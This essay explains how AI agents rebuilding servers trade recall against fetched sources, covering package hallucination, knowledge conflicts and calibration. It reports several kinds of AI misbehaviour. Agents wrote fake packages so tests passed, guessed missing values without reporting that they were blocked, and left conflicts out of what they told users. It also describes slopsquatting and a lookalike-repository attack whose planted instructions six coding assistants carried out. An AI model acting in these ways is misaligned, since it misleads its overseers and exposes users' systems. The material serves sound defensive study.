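# Recall or Verified Source: How AI Agents Should Rebuild Installers, Configurations and System State

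## The choice between remembering and looking up

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act on a computer. The software gives the model a task, then repeatedly runs the commands the model writes and returns the results until the task is complete or something stops it. People increasingly use such agents for system administration, including installing programs, repairing servers and rebuilding machines from scratch. This work depends on exact facts. A package name with one wrong letter may refer to a different package, and a configuration file with one missing line can leave a private page open to the internet.

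An agent can get such a fact by fetching it or inspecting the machine, or it can write the fact from *recall*, meaning what the model can state from its trained weights alone. Researchers also call this parametric memory, because the weights are the model's parameters. Recall is quick and often right, but a correctly recalled line and an invented one look alike, and a server will often accept either.

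### The agent and its files

The software around the model is the *harness*. *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) proposes that a harness must have four parts: a loop of reasoning, action and observation; tools through which the model can perceive and change something outside itself; some management of the text the model sees; and at least one control that works whether or not the model complies. A tool is an action available to the model, such as reading a file, running a shell command or searching the web. In Anthropic's *Glossary* for its coding agent, Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it.

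Hooks are a particularly useful control for installing software. A *hook* is a program that the harness always runs at a fixed point, such as before a file is written to disk, and that can block the action. *YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) explains that when a hook blocks a write, the model receives the hook's message instead of a result and can try again. An instruction in the prompt to check version numbers can't block a write, and the model may ignore it.

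*Artifacts* are the files an agent uses to build or run a system. An installer is a script or package that puts a program on the machine. A configuration file sets how the program behaves, such as which address it listens on, which certificate it presents and what each user may see. Most programs also depend on packages that other people wrote. A *registry* is the public service that distributes the packages of one ecosystem, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. A project's *manifest* lists the packages the project requires, often with a range of acceptable versions. Its *lockfile* records the exact versions the package manager selected, usually with digests, which are short fingerprints of each file's bytes. *HerAgent* (2026) adds operating-system packages, language runtimes and assumptions about the build to what an agent must reconstruct before a coding project will run.

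### A server with a dead disk

Suppose a small firm's booking site runs on one Linux server, where the program nginx passes browser requests to a Python application. The server's disk fails. The hosting company installs a new disk with a fresh operating system, and the owner asks an agent to get the site running again. The application's code, manifest and lockfile are still in an online repository. A backup from last month holds the nginx configuration, and the site's payment company publishes an install script for its component.

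The agent needs to know the identity and version of each package or repository, the exact contents of the install script and configuration files, and the *system state*, meaning what is currently installed, configured, stored and running on the machine.

| Fact | Recall | Fetching | Direct observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Write the package name or repository address from memory | Read the name in the manifest; check the vendor's page for the address | Read the address stored in a surviving copy of the code |
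| Version | Type a version number | Read the lockfile, or query the registry for the newest release | Query the program on a twin server that still works |
| Contents | Write an install script and an nginx configuration that look right | Download the vendor's script; restore the configuration from the backup | Print the files from the twin server |
| System state | Assume what a fresh Linux server usually contains | Read the firm's setup notes | List the packages, services, open ports and free disk space |

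Training prepares a model very unevenly to recall names and version numbers. The name nginx appears so often in public text that it is among the safest to recall. Models recall newer and more obscure names less reliably. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) reports that models made up the owner of 92% of recent trending repositories on GitHub, the code-hosting site. Version numbers keep changing after training ends. Sharma and colleagues had two coding agents set up jobs for GitHub's automation service, where no package manager command supplies the number. In all 30 runs, each agent declared an outdated version, such as version 4 of a standard component that had reached 7.0.1. On PyPI, the same agents declared no outdated versions, mostly because they used a command that looks up the latest release and writes it into the manifest.

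The firm's nginx configuration was probably never public, so a model can recall only what such files usually look like. The state of the new disk did not exist during training, so the model cannot recall it.

*LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this last problem by treating an agent's work as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of acting with incomplete information. The environment has a true state *s*, which the agent never sees directly. The agent receives an observation *o*, which shows part of *s*, updates its belief state *b*, and chooses its next action from *b*. Suppose that in *s*, another program on the rebuilt server already occupies the port that nginx needs. Until the agent runs a command that reveals this, *b* can contain a free port, and every later step based on that belief inherits the mistake.

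### Why recall is tempting

Recall needs no network connection, password or waiting, which is useful on a half-built server. It also rarely fails visibly. If the payment company's website is down, the download command returns an error and the agent has to deal with it. But an agent that retains only a rough outline of the install script from training will still produce a script with comments and sensible variable names.

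And there is a real case for it. Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, treat recall and reading as substitutes. For a given edit, let *C* be the set of facts that must be right, *R* the facts in the text in front of the model, and *K* the facts it can recall. What they call coherence debt is the number of required facts that neither channel covers:

D = |C ∖ (R ∪ K)|

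On this account, it doesn't matter which channel supplies a fact, as long as one does. The experiments mostly support this. The researchers invented four programming libraries that no model could have seen in training and asked models to migrate code from the old version of each library to the new one. Without files or tools, none of 154 attempts met any of the 12 requirements. With the rules and source files in the prompt, 299 of 300 met at least nine. The researchers then tried a similar task on Pydantic, a popular Python library, again without files or tools. Using recall alone, 32 of 36 attempts passed the same 53 of 79 tests. When the researchers renamed everything in the library so that memorized names no longer matched, 66 of 70 attempts passed only 24.

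So an agent that never trusted recall would waste a lot of effort looking up things the model already has right. But the formula leaves out that a required fact may fall outside *K* without any sign to the agent. In a further test, the same researchers gave agents tools but withheld every fact that the task required. In 17 of 46 trials, the agents reported that they were blocked. In the others they mostly went ahead, guessing values or in some cases writing the missing file themselves. Claude Opus reported the problem in all eight of its trials, while GPT-5 reported it in none of its eight.

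Models do search when a question looks like it needs searching. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026) tested five commercial models on widely known facts and on facts from news published after their training. Two of the models searched on over 90% of the news questions and only 1% of the familiar ones, which is close to ideal. But wording that pointed to a date partly triggered these searches. On recent questions without such wording, the two models' scores on a measure that rewards searching when it is needed fell from about 0.72 to 0.57–0.58. A request like "Get the booking site running again" also contains no date. Though server work differs from quiz questions, the result suggests that an agent may fail to search for a version number because nothing in the request makes the number look recent.

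### Why a wrong file can run

A *reconstruction* is an artifact that an agent writes anew in place of one it did not fetch or restore. Suppose the agent writes a new nginx configuration instead of restoring the backup. nginx checks the file's syntax before it starts, but it can't check whether the file matches the firm's old configuration. If the old file restricted the staff page to the office network and the new one lacks that rule, nginx still starts without an error, because a configuration that leaves the staff page open is valid. The booking page loads, and the agent reports success.

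In *IaC Generation with LLMs*, Nekrasov, Fossati and colleagues (2025) had models write files for Terraform, a tool that creates cloud servers and networks from written descriptions. They checked whether each file was technically valid, then whether it described what the user had asked for. When the models were given relevant documentation, 75.3% of the files passed the first check but only 62.6% passed both, so about one valid file in six described the wrong system. Newer models may well do better, but the gap between the two checks would remain, because a validator has no access to what the user intended.

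Weak checks make the problem worse. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026) cites an evaluation in which 90% of repositories passed a static check for missing packages, but only 38% passed when the evaluators loaded the packages in the finished environment.

### Three things called memory

An agent has more than one kind of memory, so saying that a fact came from "memory" can leave its source unclear. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) separates memory in the weights from memory in stored text, and memory within a task from memory across tasks. For the server, these distinctions give three cases.

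Recall from training covers nothing after training ended, and it usually comes without a date or source.

The record of the current session, by contrast, consists of what the agent actually read or observed: file contents, command output, and the owner's requests. This record sits in the context window, the limited stretch of text the model can process at once. It can go out of date; for example, a package list from an hour ago won't show what the agent has installed since. It can also lose detail, because Claude Code replaces the older conversation with a summary when the window fills. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the summary keeps the user's requests and key code snippets but may lose detailed early instructions. An agent that read the nginx backup before the summary and writes the file afterward may no longer have the exact text. It can open the backup again, or it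 can fill the gaps from recall, possibly without any sign that it has stopped relying on the record.

An agent can also keep notes from one session to the next. Claude Code keeps such notes for each project and loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of their index when a session starts. These notes are separate from instruction files such as CLAUDE.md, which people write for the agent. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) found no memory across sessions in five of the agents whose source code it examined. Saved notes can become outdated. For the booking site, a note about the old disk's layout was true when the agent wrote it but is now false. An agent may also fail to use a correct note. In one set of tests in *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), the right value was among the notes the agent could see in 55 episodes, and the agent acted on it in 30 of them.

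### Authoritative for what?

Advice to look something up should also say where, because the right source depends on the question. Suppose an agent is rebuilding a site after a crash, and the lockfile lists version 4.1 of a package while PyPI lists 4.3. Both can be correct, because the lockfile is the *authoritative source* (the one to rely on when sources differ) for the version the site ran on before the crash, while PyPI is authoritative for the newest release. An agent restoring the old site should read the lockfile. If it has been told to upgrade, it should query PyPI, and may then have to check whether the application still works.

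The best source for each of the other facts also depends on the fact. The payment company's published script is the *canonical* version, the one its maintainer treats as official, but the company is not an authority on which port the firm's application uses. Last month's backup establishes what the configuration was last month, but if the owner changed a rule two weeks ago, the owner is a better source for that rule. Only the new disk itself can establish what is on it now. A digest or signature can help to show that a file is the one its publisher released, but not that it was the right file to fetch.

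Looking something up in a live source can also give a wrong answer. In experiments by Sharma and colleagues, one agent twice queried a Java package search service whose index was out of date, and so got an old version number.

### How much of this anyone has measured

The evidence is strongest for facts that a program can score. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) could check 199,840 pieces of generated code for invented package names because a name either exists in the registry or does not. Version numbers are nearly as easy to score. Much research also covers knowledge conflicts, where a document contradicts what the model recalls. Whole installers and configuration files are harder to score, since two files can differ in many lines and still do the same thing, while a difference of one line can change what a file does.

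The closest direct measurement is a small student project by Matter. Matter built test repositories that needed a package the agents could not legitimately obtain, for example because it was on a private server. In one comparison with no rule against faking the package, the agent wrote a fake in all 16 runs so that the tests would pass. The study's two harnesses mostly recorded such runs as successes. But Matter had made up the missing packages, so the agent had no original to recall or fetch. When Matter removed publicly available components from three real repositories, the agent recovered all three correctly. The booking site is mostly like those three cases, since a backup and a vendor's download page are available. The fake packages are therefore weak evidence of how often an agent would ignore such sources.

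*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) addresses this choice indirectly. Agents had to fill in missing pieces of well-known open-source programs without network access. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to retrieve the original source code in 50% of its runs, while none of the other four models did so in more than 3.5%. GLM 5.3, the only model whose reasoning the researchers could read, mentioned remembering the original code in 64% of its reasoning traces. The researchers did not score the recalled code for accuracy because they could not tell which version of the program it was supposed to be.

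## What a model does when a document contradicts its memory

Suppose the agent rebuilding the booking site reads in a Python package's current documentation that a function's parameter has a new name, but still uses the old name in its code. This can happen because a model draws on its training for every line it writes, even when it has just read the correct text, and that training may have included thousands of examples with the old name.

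Fetching a source doesn't guarantee that the model will use it. Researchers have measured how often models follow the fetched text over their memory, though mostly with small or old models. The rate varies a lot with the kind of fact and how the text presents it.

### Why recall goes stale

A model's training data ends at its *training cutoff*, and later events don't change its weights. A program uses a library (a package of ready-made code) through its API, which is the set of functions the library offers and the parameters each function accepts. Maintainers often change APIs. If they rename a parameter a month after the cutoff, the model can recall only the old name.

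Recall can also be wrong about changes made before the training cutoff. *LibEvoBench* (2026), a test of what models know about particular library versions, points out that training data mixes code and documentation from many versions of the same library. A model may have seen both an old parameter and its replacement without learning which versions use each. It can then write code that is correct for some version of the library but not the one installed.

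Models also recall common facts much better than rare ones. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) tested 31 models on several kinds of facts. When the prompt contained no contradicting text, models with at least 1.4 billion parameters recalled at least 85% of world capitals and official languages. The smaller models in two older families couldn't name the author of any book in the test. Recall improved steadily with model size, rising in one family from 13% of all the facts to 53%.

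A fact that a model recalls well may be harder to correct. The researchers gave the models prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London", then asked for the capital. Larger models tended to give the recalled answer more often. 17 of the 31 models also gave it clearly more often for countries that people write about a lot. The largest model in the test, Qwen3-32B, showed no such pattern, perhaps because it had trained on so much text that it knew the obscure countries well too. If the same holds for software libraries, documentation may be least effective at correcting a model's memory when a very popular library has changed.

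### How researchers define a conflict

*That's Deprecated! Understanding, Detecting, and Steering Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Bae, Churchwell and colleagues, 2025) turns the idea of a *knowledge conflict*, in which a text contradicts what the model recalls, into a procedure. Let *M* be the model and *q* a question or programming task.

1. Give the model *q* alone and record its answer, *y* = *M*(*q*). This answer counts as the model's parametric knowledge.
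2. Use a template *T* to write a context that contradicts the answer, *c′* = *T*(*q*, *y*).
3. Give the model both and record the new answer, *y′* = *M*(*c′*, *q*).
4. Classify *y′* as parametric if it sticks with the recalled answer, conflicting if it follows the context, and other if it does neither.

Under this definition, whether a document conflicts with memory depends on the model, because two models may recall different things. The labels also don't show which answer is correct, since a parametric answer can be right when the one that follows the context is wrong.

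In the programming version, the researchers had three small Llama 3 models solve short Python problems. They then posed each problem again, with a prompt stating that Python had removed a function or operator used in the solution. The largest model, with 8 billion parameters, still used the "removed" function in about 83% of its answers, and the smallest, with 1 billion, did so in about 95%. When the prompt also named an identical replacement function, the largest model used only the replacement in 26% of its answers, only the old function in 52%, and both in 14%.

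Ignoring the prompt was sometimes correct in this experiment. Python hasn't removed its plus sign, so a model that keeps using it after reading otherwise is right about Python. Other prompts described an imaginary language, and there the model should have followed the text. The experiment mostly shows that one surprising sentence had little effect on how small models wrote code in 2025. Similar sentences had far more effect on facts that the models knew less well. In question answering, the largest model kept its recalled capital 99% of the time after a plain contradiction, but its recalled Olympic medalist only 9% of the time.

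### When the library really has changed

Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, ran the more useful experiment, using accurate documents. They took 270 API changes, all made after December 2023, from the release notes of eight popular Python libraries. The changes removed or deprecated a function in 45 cases, modified one in 128 and added one in 97. They then asked 11 models, all with earlier training cutoffs, to write a short example of each change.

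Every prompt included a short note describing the change, for example that SciPy had dropped its histogram function and programmers should call NumPy's instead. A fuller version added the official documentation, with the function's parameters and usage notes. A separate model, GPT-5 mini, judged whether each answer made at least some use of the change, and its verdicts matched those of human judges 91.4% of the time on a sample. The researchers ran only the answers that passed this filter, each with the library version that introduced the change.

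| Material in the prompt | Answers that used the change | Share of those that ran | Share of all answers that used the change and ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short note | 74.64% | 42.55% | 34% |
| Note and documentation | 92.87% | 66.36% | 58% |
| Note, documentation and self-check | about 95% | about 73.9% | 67% |

The last column comes from adding up the study's counts for all 2,970 attempts, while the other columns average across models and kinds of change. It is the column that matters to someone who wants working code. With only a short note, models produced a working example of the new usage in about one attempt in three.

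For the self-check, the prompt told the model to reason before writing code and then to compare the code with the documentation. The model had to confirm, for example, that it had used no removed functions and invented no parameters. The researchers report a relative gain of 11.33% in the share of answers that ran, from 66.36% to about 73.9%. About four fifths of the gain came from the checking afterward, and the reasoning beforehand added little.

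Modified functions, like the one with the renamed parameter in the booking site example, gave the models the most trouble. Even with the documentation, only 58.19% of the answers that used the modified version ran. The researchers suggest that a small change to a familiar function creates a stronger conflict than a new function does, because the model has already learned how to call the old version.

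In one of the two groups of errors that remained after self-checking, the model didn't use the change at all. This group contains 195 attempts. The model left out what the note required in 42.1% of them, used only the old function in 16.4%, and mixed old and new in 12.3%. When the change was a new function, 63% of these failures involved a function that doesn't exist. In one case, GPT-4o mini had the documentation for NumPy's new `unique_values` function but called the older `unique` function and stored the result in a variable named `unique_values`.

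In another 781 attempts, the model used the change but the code failed to run. Wrong parameters caused 26.6% of these failures, and false assumptions about what the function does caused 16%. GPT-4o mini, for instance, correctly called a new SciPy function for numerical integration but misspelled the rule name "genz-malik" as "genz-malek".

Nearly half of the 781 failures were unrelated to the change, mostly syntax errors and similar mistakes, so they don't show a model relying on memory over the document. The study also didn't test functions that stayed the same, so we can't tell how often these models would have failed anyway. All of the models have training data that ends before 2024, most have fewer than 35 billion parameters, and the strongest was GPT-4o mini, so I would not expect a current agent to fail on a third of these tasks. The order of the results is more likely to hold: full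 documentation helps more than a note, and checking the code against the documentation helps further.

### What newer models do

Later tests of library use support that order. In *LibEvoBench*, putting the correct documentation in the prompt raised accuracy at calling library functions by 10 to 20 percentage points. *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) compared plain prompting with a system that retrieved documentation and checked the result automatically. Across 300 tasks and five models, the system reduced the use of outdated and nonexistent libraries. GPT-5 typically needed fewer rounds of correction than the weaker models.

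*NovelAPIBench* (2026) found that a short selection from the documentation can provide much of the benefit of the full text. It recommends runnable examples together with the function's signature, meaning its name and parameters. The signature is especially important for a changed function, because an example may not show the part that changed.

None of these tests isolates whether the strongest current models override a document they have read. The closest evidence comes from question answering, where researchers have studied conflicts for longer and reached results that seem to contradict each other. When Longpre and colleagues (2021) swapped one name for another in a passage, models kept their recalled answer 47% of the time. Xie and colleagues (2024) used fluent passages that argued for the false answer, and models followed the text 96% of the time. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric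 Conflict* (2026) attributes the gap between these two results to the quality of the passages.

Fouilhé and colleagues found the same tendency. Replacing a bare false statement with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens (words or pieces of words) made all 31 of their models more likely to follow the text. They also found that changing only the wording of the question could shift how often a model gave the recalled answer by up to 95 percentage points. The same model can produce opposite results when asked for Poland's capital in the usual way and when given "Of course, the capital of Poland is" to complete. A single percentage for how often a model follows documents over its memory therefore doesn't mean much.

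*Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) tested more recent models, including GPT-5.4, Claude, Gemini and two open-weight models. On all but one of its question sets, the models usually followed the text, though GPT and Claude kept their recalled answers more often than the others. Following the text helps an agent that has the right documentation open, but it can mislead an agent that has opened the wrong page. *Three Regimes* cites a test in which GPT-5.2's accuracy on questions that called for recalled knowledge fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when a plausible passage contradicted it.

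The study also looked at whether the models mentioned the conflict. Gemini and the open-weight models often noted it in their reasoning but left it out of the explanation they gave the user. Claude mentioned conflicts far more in the explanation than in the reasoning. The models mentioned conflicts least on the set of questions that misled them most. If an agent restores a setting from last month's backup but recalls a different value, the owner might well know which is right, but can help only if the agent mentions the conflict.

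An operator can also state a policy in the prompt. *FutureBench* (2026) includes one prompt that tells the model to prefer the supplied text over its own knowledge when the two conflict, and another that tells it to judge first whether the text is reliable. The first, simpler policy seems right to me for library documentation from the maintainer's own site, because the maintainer decides what the parameters are called.

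### Making the document count for more

Another approach changes how the model chooses each token. A model gives every possible next token a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. *Context-aware decoding* computes the scores twice, once with the document in the prompt and once without it, and then exaggerates the difference. In the notation of Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding*, slightly simplified, the probability of a token *y* is

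p(y) = softmax[(1 + α) · s_doc(y) − α · s_mem(y)]

Here s_doc is the score with the document, s_mem is the score without it, and α sets the strength of the correction. With α = 0 the model writes as usual.

Suppose only two tokens are possible for the renamed parameter, the old name and the new one. These scores are invented for illustration.

| | Score of old name | Score of new name | Probability of new name |
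|---|---|---|---|
| Without the document | 3 | 0 | 5% |
| With the document | 2 | 1.5 | 38% |
| Context-aware decoding, α = 1 | 2 × 2 − 3 = 1 | 2 × 1.5 − 0 = 3 | 88% |

The document shifted the model's scores a long way toward the new name, but not enough to change its choice. Doubling those scores and subtracting the scores it gives without the document makes the model choose the new name.

The same arithmetic can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Suppose the document is about a different function and the recalled name is still right. Without the document, the right name scores 4 and a wrong one scores 0. With it, the scores are 3 and 1.5, which still gives the right name a probability of 82%. Context-aware decoding changes these scores to 2 and 3, so the model picks the wrong name.

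Zhou and colleagues found this effect when they tested context-aware decoding on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. It raised accuracy from 47.2% to 56.0% on questions whose passages contradicted the original answers, but lowered it from 88.6% to 55.8% on TriviaQA, a set of ordinary quiz questions. An agent reads many files that don't contradict anything it recalls, so the loss in accuracy would far outweigh the gain.

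Their own method first uses a small classifier to predict whether there is a conflict, based on how the model divides its attention between the document and the text it is generating. If the classifier finds no conflict, the model writes as usual. Otherwise, the method applies the formula above but adjusts α according to how much the model already seems to rely on the document. With this method, the same Llama model scored 65.3% on the contradicting passages and 88.0% on TriviaQA. That is about twice the earlier gain on the contradicting passages, with almost none of the earlier loss on TriviaQA.

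It isn't clear that such a detector would work on code, because Zhou and colleagues tested theirs on question answering. Bae and colleagues tested whether a detector could transfer from question answering to code. They used *probes*, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. Probes trained and tested on code were almost perfect, but they may partly have picked up on the wording, because the conflicting prompts all followed a few templates. Probes trained on quiz questions and tested on code mostly did no better than chance. The often-quoted accuracy of 80.65% is the peak at one layer of the largest model. When the researchers used the same approach to push that model toward one source or the other while it wrote code, they succeeded in 12.6% of cases.

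All of these methods need access to the model's scores or activations, which an agent generally doesn't have when it uses a commercial model over the internet. The methods also can't detect errors in the document, so when the document is wrong, giving it more weight makes the answer worse.

### Whether a model can tell what it doesn't know

A document can contradict a model's memory only once the agent opens it, and often the agent will open one only if the model detects that its recall may be inadequate. *LibEvoBench* makes this point about coding agents, which retrieve documentation or inspect installed packages only when they detect a gap. So it matters a great deal whether models are *calibrated*, meaning their confidence matches how often they are right.

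The firm Artificial Analysis measures something close to this. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* asks factual questions in fields including law, health and software engineering, and lets the model decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is

incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model failed to get right, where it would have done better to admit that it didn't know. The denominator leaves out questions that the model answered correctly, so the rate is not the share of all answers that are wrong.

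By this measure, GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort setting has a rate of 59%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a rate of 4%, the lowest of any model on the test, and Gemini 4 Carbon has 11%. The rates differ widely even though all three models are near the frontier.

A model can know a lot and still have a high hallucination rate. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy in the set of results that includes the Gemini models, answering 68% of questions correctly. Its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, was 46, so it must have answered about 22% of questions wrongly. That is a hallucination rate of roughly 69%, and about one wrong answer for every three right ones. The wrong answers would look much like the right ones to a user. Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score,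 54, so a model can also know a lot and decline to answer fairly often.

How developers grade models may be part of the cause. Artificial Analysis (2025) argues that most tests reward correct answers and don't penalize wrong ones, so guessing is the best policy. Changes in training seem to affect this habit. On an earlier edition of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded a fall from 92% for GPT-6 Astra's predecessor to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. The 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from a newer edition without the easiest questions, so it doesn't show that the later model is worse.

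An agent can look up the answer, which the test doesn't score. A model that guesses on the test might still run a command to check a version number, particularly if its instructions require it. But the test gives the model an easy way to decline, whereas a model writing a configuration file isn't prompted to consider whether it is sure of the next line.

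## Recalled names: packages and repositories that are not what was meant

Package names are short and follow familiar patterns, so a model can easily produce one that sounds right but doesn't exist. If the booking site needs to send PDF receipts, for example, the agent might write `pip install`, the command that installs packages from PyPI, followed by a name it recalls. If nobody has registered that name, pip reports an error. If the name belongs to a different package from the one the agent meant, pip installs that package, and the agent may not notice.

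When a model names a package that doesn't exist, researchers call the error a *package hallucination*. It is a reliability problem because the installation fails, and a security problem because an attacker may later publish a malicious package under that name.

### From a recalled name to running code

pip has no way to tell which project the agent meant. It sends the exact name to PyPI and downloads whatever package holds that name. Anyone with an email address can publish a package, and neither PyPI nor npm reviews first uploads, according to Churilov. Whoever claims an unused name first therefore controls what everyone who installs it will receive.

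Installing a package can be enough to run an attacker's code. Many packages include an install script, which the package manager runs automatically. *package security defenses for ai agents* (2026) describes these scripts as the most common route for malicious packages and points out that agents can't judge whether a script is legitimate. The script usually runs with the agent's permissions, so on the booking server it might be able to read the database password or the key to the payment company's service.

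This attack is known as *slopsquatting*. *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025) traces the word to an April 2025 conversation about registries' logs of failed requests. These logs show which missing packages people keep trying to install. A registry could use them to protect those names, but an attacker who saw them would know which names to claim.

The attack works best when models repeat the same mistake, which they often do. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) took 500 prompts that had produced invented names and ran each one ten more times. Of the invented names, 43% reappeared in all ten runs and 39% never reappeared.

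### How often models invent packages

The usual baseline comes from the same study, in which Spracklen and colleagues had 16 models write 576,000 Python and JavaScript code samples. They then identified the packages the code needed, partly by asking the models. Of 2.23 million package names, 19.7% didn't exist. The average was 5.2% for the three commercial models, all from OpenAI, and 21.7% for the open-source models. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, 3.59%.

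Most of the invented names were not simple typos. Only 13.4% of the Python ones were within two characters of a real package name, and nearly half differed by six characters or more. About 9% were names of real JavaScript packages. Almost none were names of packages that had since disappeared from PyPI.

Churilov ran the same prompts on five newer models in April 2026 and collected 199,840 responses. In November 2026, Churilov checked the names against the live registries with two methods, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. A name counted as invented only if no package had that name when the model wrote it.

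| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Responses with an invented name |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% |

GPT-5.4-mini is the worst by one measure and the best by the other because it gave no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts. It also ran at its lowest reasoning setting, so its typical rates may differ.

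The best of these models is about level with GPT-4 Turbo two years earlier, and the open-weight model, DeepSeek V3.2, is no longer far behind the others. But the comparison with 2024 isn't exact and may favor the newer models. Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, found that earlier methods counted modules built into a programming language as invented packages, because those modules don't appear in a registry. In their own tests, this mistake raised the rate for Python by as much as 9.4 percentage points. Churilov excluded built-in modules, as well as many correct import statements that use a different name from the package, such as `import cv2`, which loads `opencv-python`. The 2024 rates may therefore be too high. The 2026 rates may be too low, since the published prompts could have been in the newer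 models' training data.

The models Churilov tested also had no tools, and stronger models have come out since. An agent that can query PyPI has a chance to correct itself, so its final install commands could contain far fewer invented names.

All five models invented the same 104 package names, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. An attacker who registered one of these names could reach users of models from four different companies. More than half of the names are one character away from that of a real package.

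Outsiders can't register some invented package names. npm lets an organization reserve a prefix, called a scope, and only that organization can publish packages under it. For instance, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote code that loads `@opentelemetry/auto`, a package that doesn't exist. An outsider can't create it because the `@opentelemetry` scope already has an owner. PyPI has no scopes, though it does block some names.

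Few people seem to be claiming invented names so far. Of the 2,282 names in the study, people registered 25 (1.1%) within about six months. One of the 25 packages carried malware, which npm removed. Two were empty, and Churilov didn't inspect the contents of the other 22. The list of 104 shared names was accidentally public during those months, but people registered those names at about the same rate as the rest. With so few registrations, the comparison could have detected only a large effect.

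At least 23 of the package names that the models suggested had hosted malware before the tests began. The registries had removed the malware, but the models kept recommending the names. Thirteen of these names still exist on npm because it replaced each malicious package with a placeholder.

Based on these figures, an invented name will usually lead to an error message rather than malware. But the risk adds up for a company whose agents install packages all day, and a single malicious package can expose every password the agent can read.

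### The wrong owner on GitHub

A GitHub address includes the owner's name and the project's name, as in `kavishdevar/librepods`, a program that makes Apple's AirPods work with other companies' devices. People tend to remember only the project's name. If someone asks an agent to "clone librepods" (download a copy of the repository), the agent has to supply the owner.

Models are very bad at recalling the owners of new projects. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 without tools. The researchers asked each model 100 times for the command to clone each of 15 projects. The models gave the wrong owner in 92.4% of answers for ten trending projects from 2025, compared with 0.9% for five projects created between 2013 and 2018. Claude Opus 4.5, the most accurate model on the recent projects, was still wrong in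 72.3% of its answers about them.

The researchers attribute the gap to training data, since the only recent projects the models got right were older than their training cutoffs. But the old projects were also far more famous. Each had over 180,000 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, while most of the recent ones had fewer than 30,000. The test can't separate the effects of age and fame, and models might also do badly on an obscure project from 2015.

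In 27% of the answers about recent projects, the owner given was an account nobody had registered. A stranger could have claimed that account, just as they could claim an unused package name.

The researchers gave similar requests for five recent projects to Cursor CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal, using three models (Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2). When the agent searched the web before cloning, 93.4% of 939 repository addresses were correct, compared with 0.9% of 442 when it didn't search.

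The agent decided when to search, so the two sets of runs may have differed in other ways. For example, one model might both search more often and have more knowledge. However, the researchers controlled the wording of the request, which strongly affected how often the agent searched.

| Request | Model | Runs with a search | Wrong addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| "clone X" | Gemini 3 Flash | 99% | 12% |
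| "clone X" | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 21% | 79% |
| "print a shell command to clone X" | Gemini 3 Flash | 2% | 98% |
| "print a shell command to clone X" | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49% | 50% |

For each model, the wording that led to more searches also led to fewer wrong addresses on the same five projects, so searching probably explains most of the difference. Users can't solve the problem by phrasing requests carefully, because the wording that helped Gemini made Claude Sonnet worse.

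The harness also matters. In Cursor CLI, Claude Opus 4.5 searched in 73% of its runs and gave no wrong addresses for the recent projects. In Google's Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Flash searched in about 15% of its runs, and 82% of its addresses were wrong.

### Why an existing name can still be wrong

Checking that a name exists shows only that somebody has registered it. The agent also needs to know whether they run the project the user meant.

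In the librepods study, most of the models gave the address as `librepods/librepods`, repeating the project's name as the owner. No such account existed, so the researchers registered it and put a copy of the real project there. After that, the wrong address passed any existence check, and its files looked right. The wrong address even looks more official than the real one, since few people would guess that the owner is `kavishdevar`.

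The researchers then tested six coding assistants, including Cursor, Windsurf and GitHub Copilot. Each fetched the lookalike in at least 7 of 20 trials, and one did so in all 20. To test the attack, the researchers added harmful instructions to the copies on their own test machines. All six assistants carried out the instructions in some trials, and none refused on the basis of the files' contents.

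Lookalikes also arise without an attacker. Another trending project, `antigravity-manager`, shares its name with other repositories. When asked to clone it through Cursor CLI, Gemini 3 Flash searched the web every time and still gave the wrong address in 55% of runs. The user had supplied only the name, which wasn't enough to identify the project.

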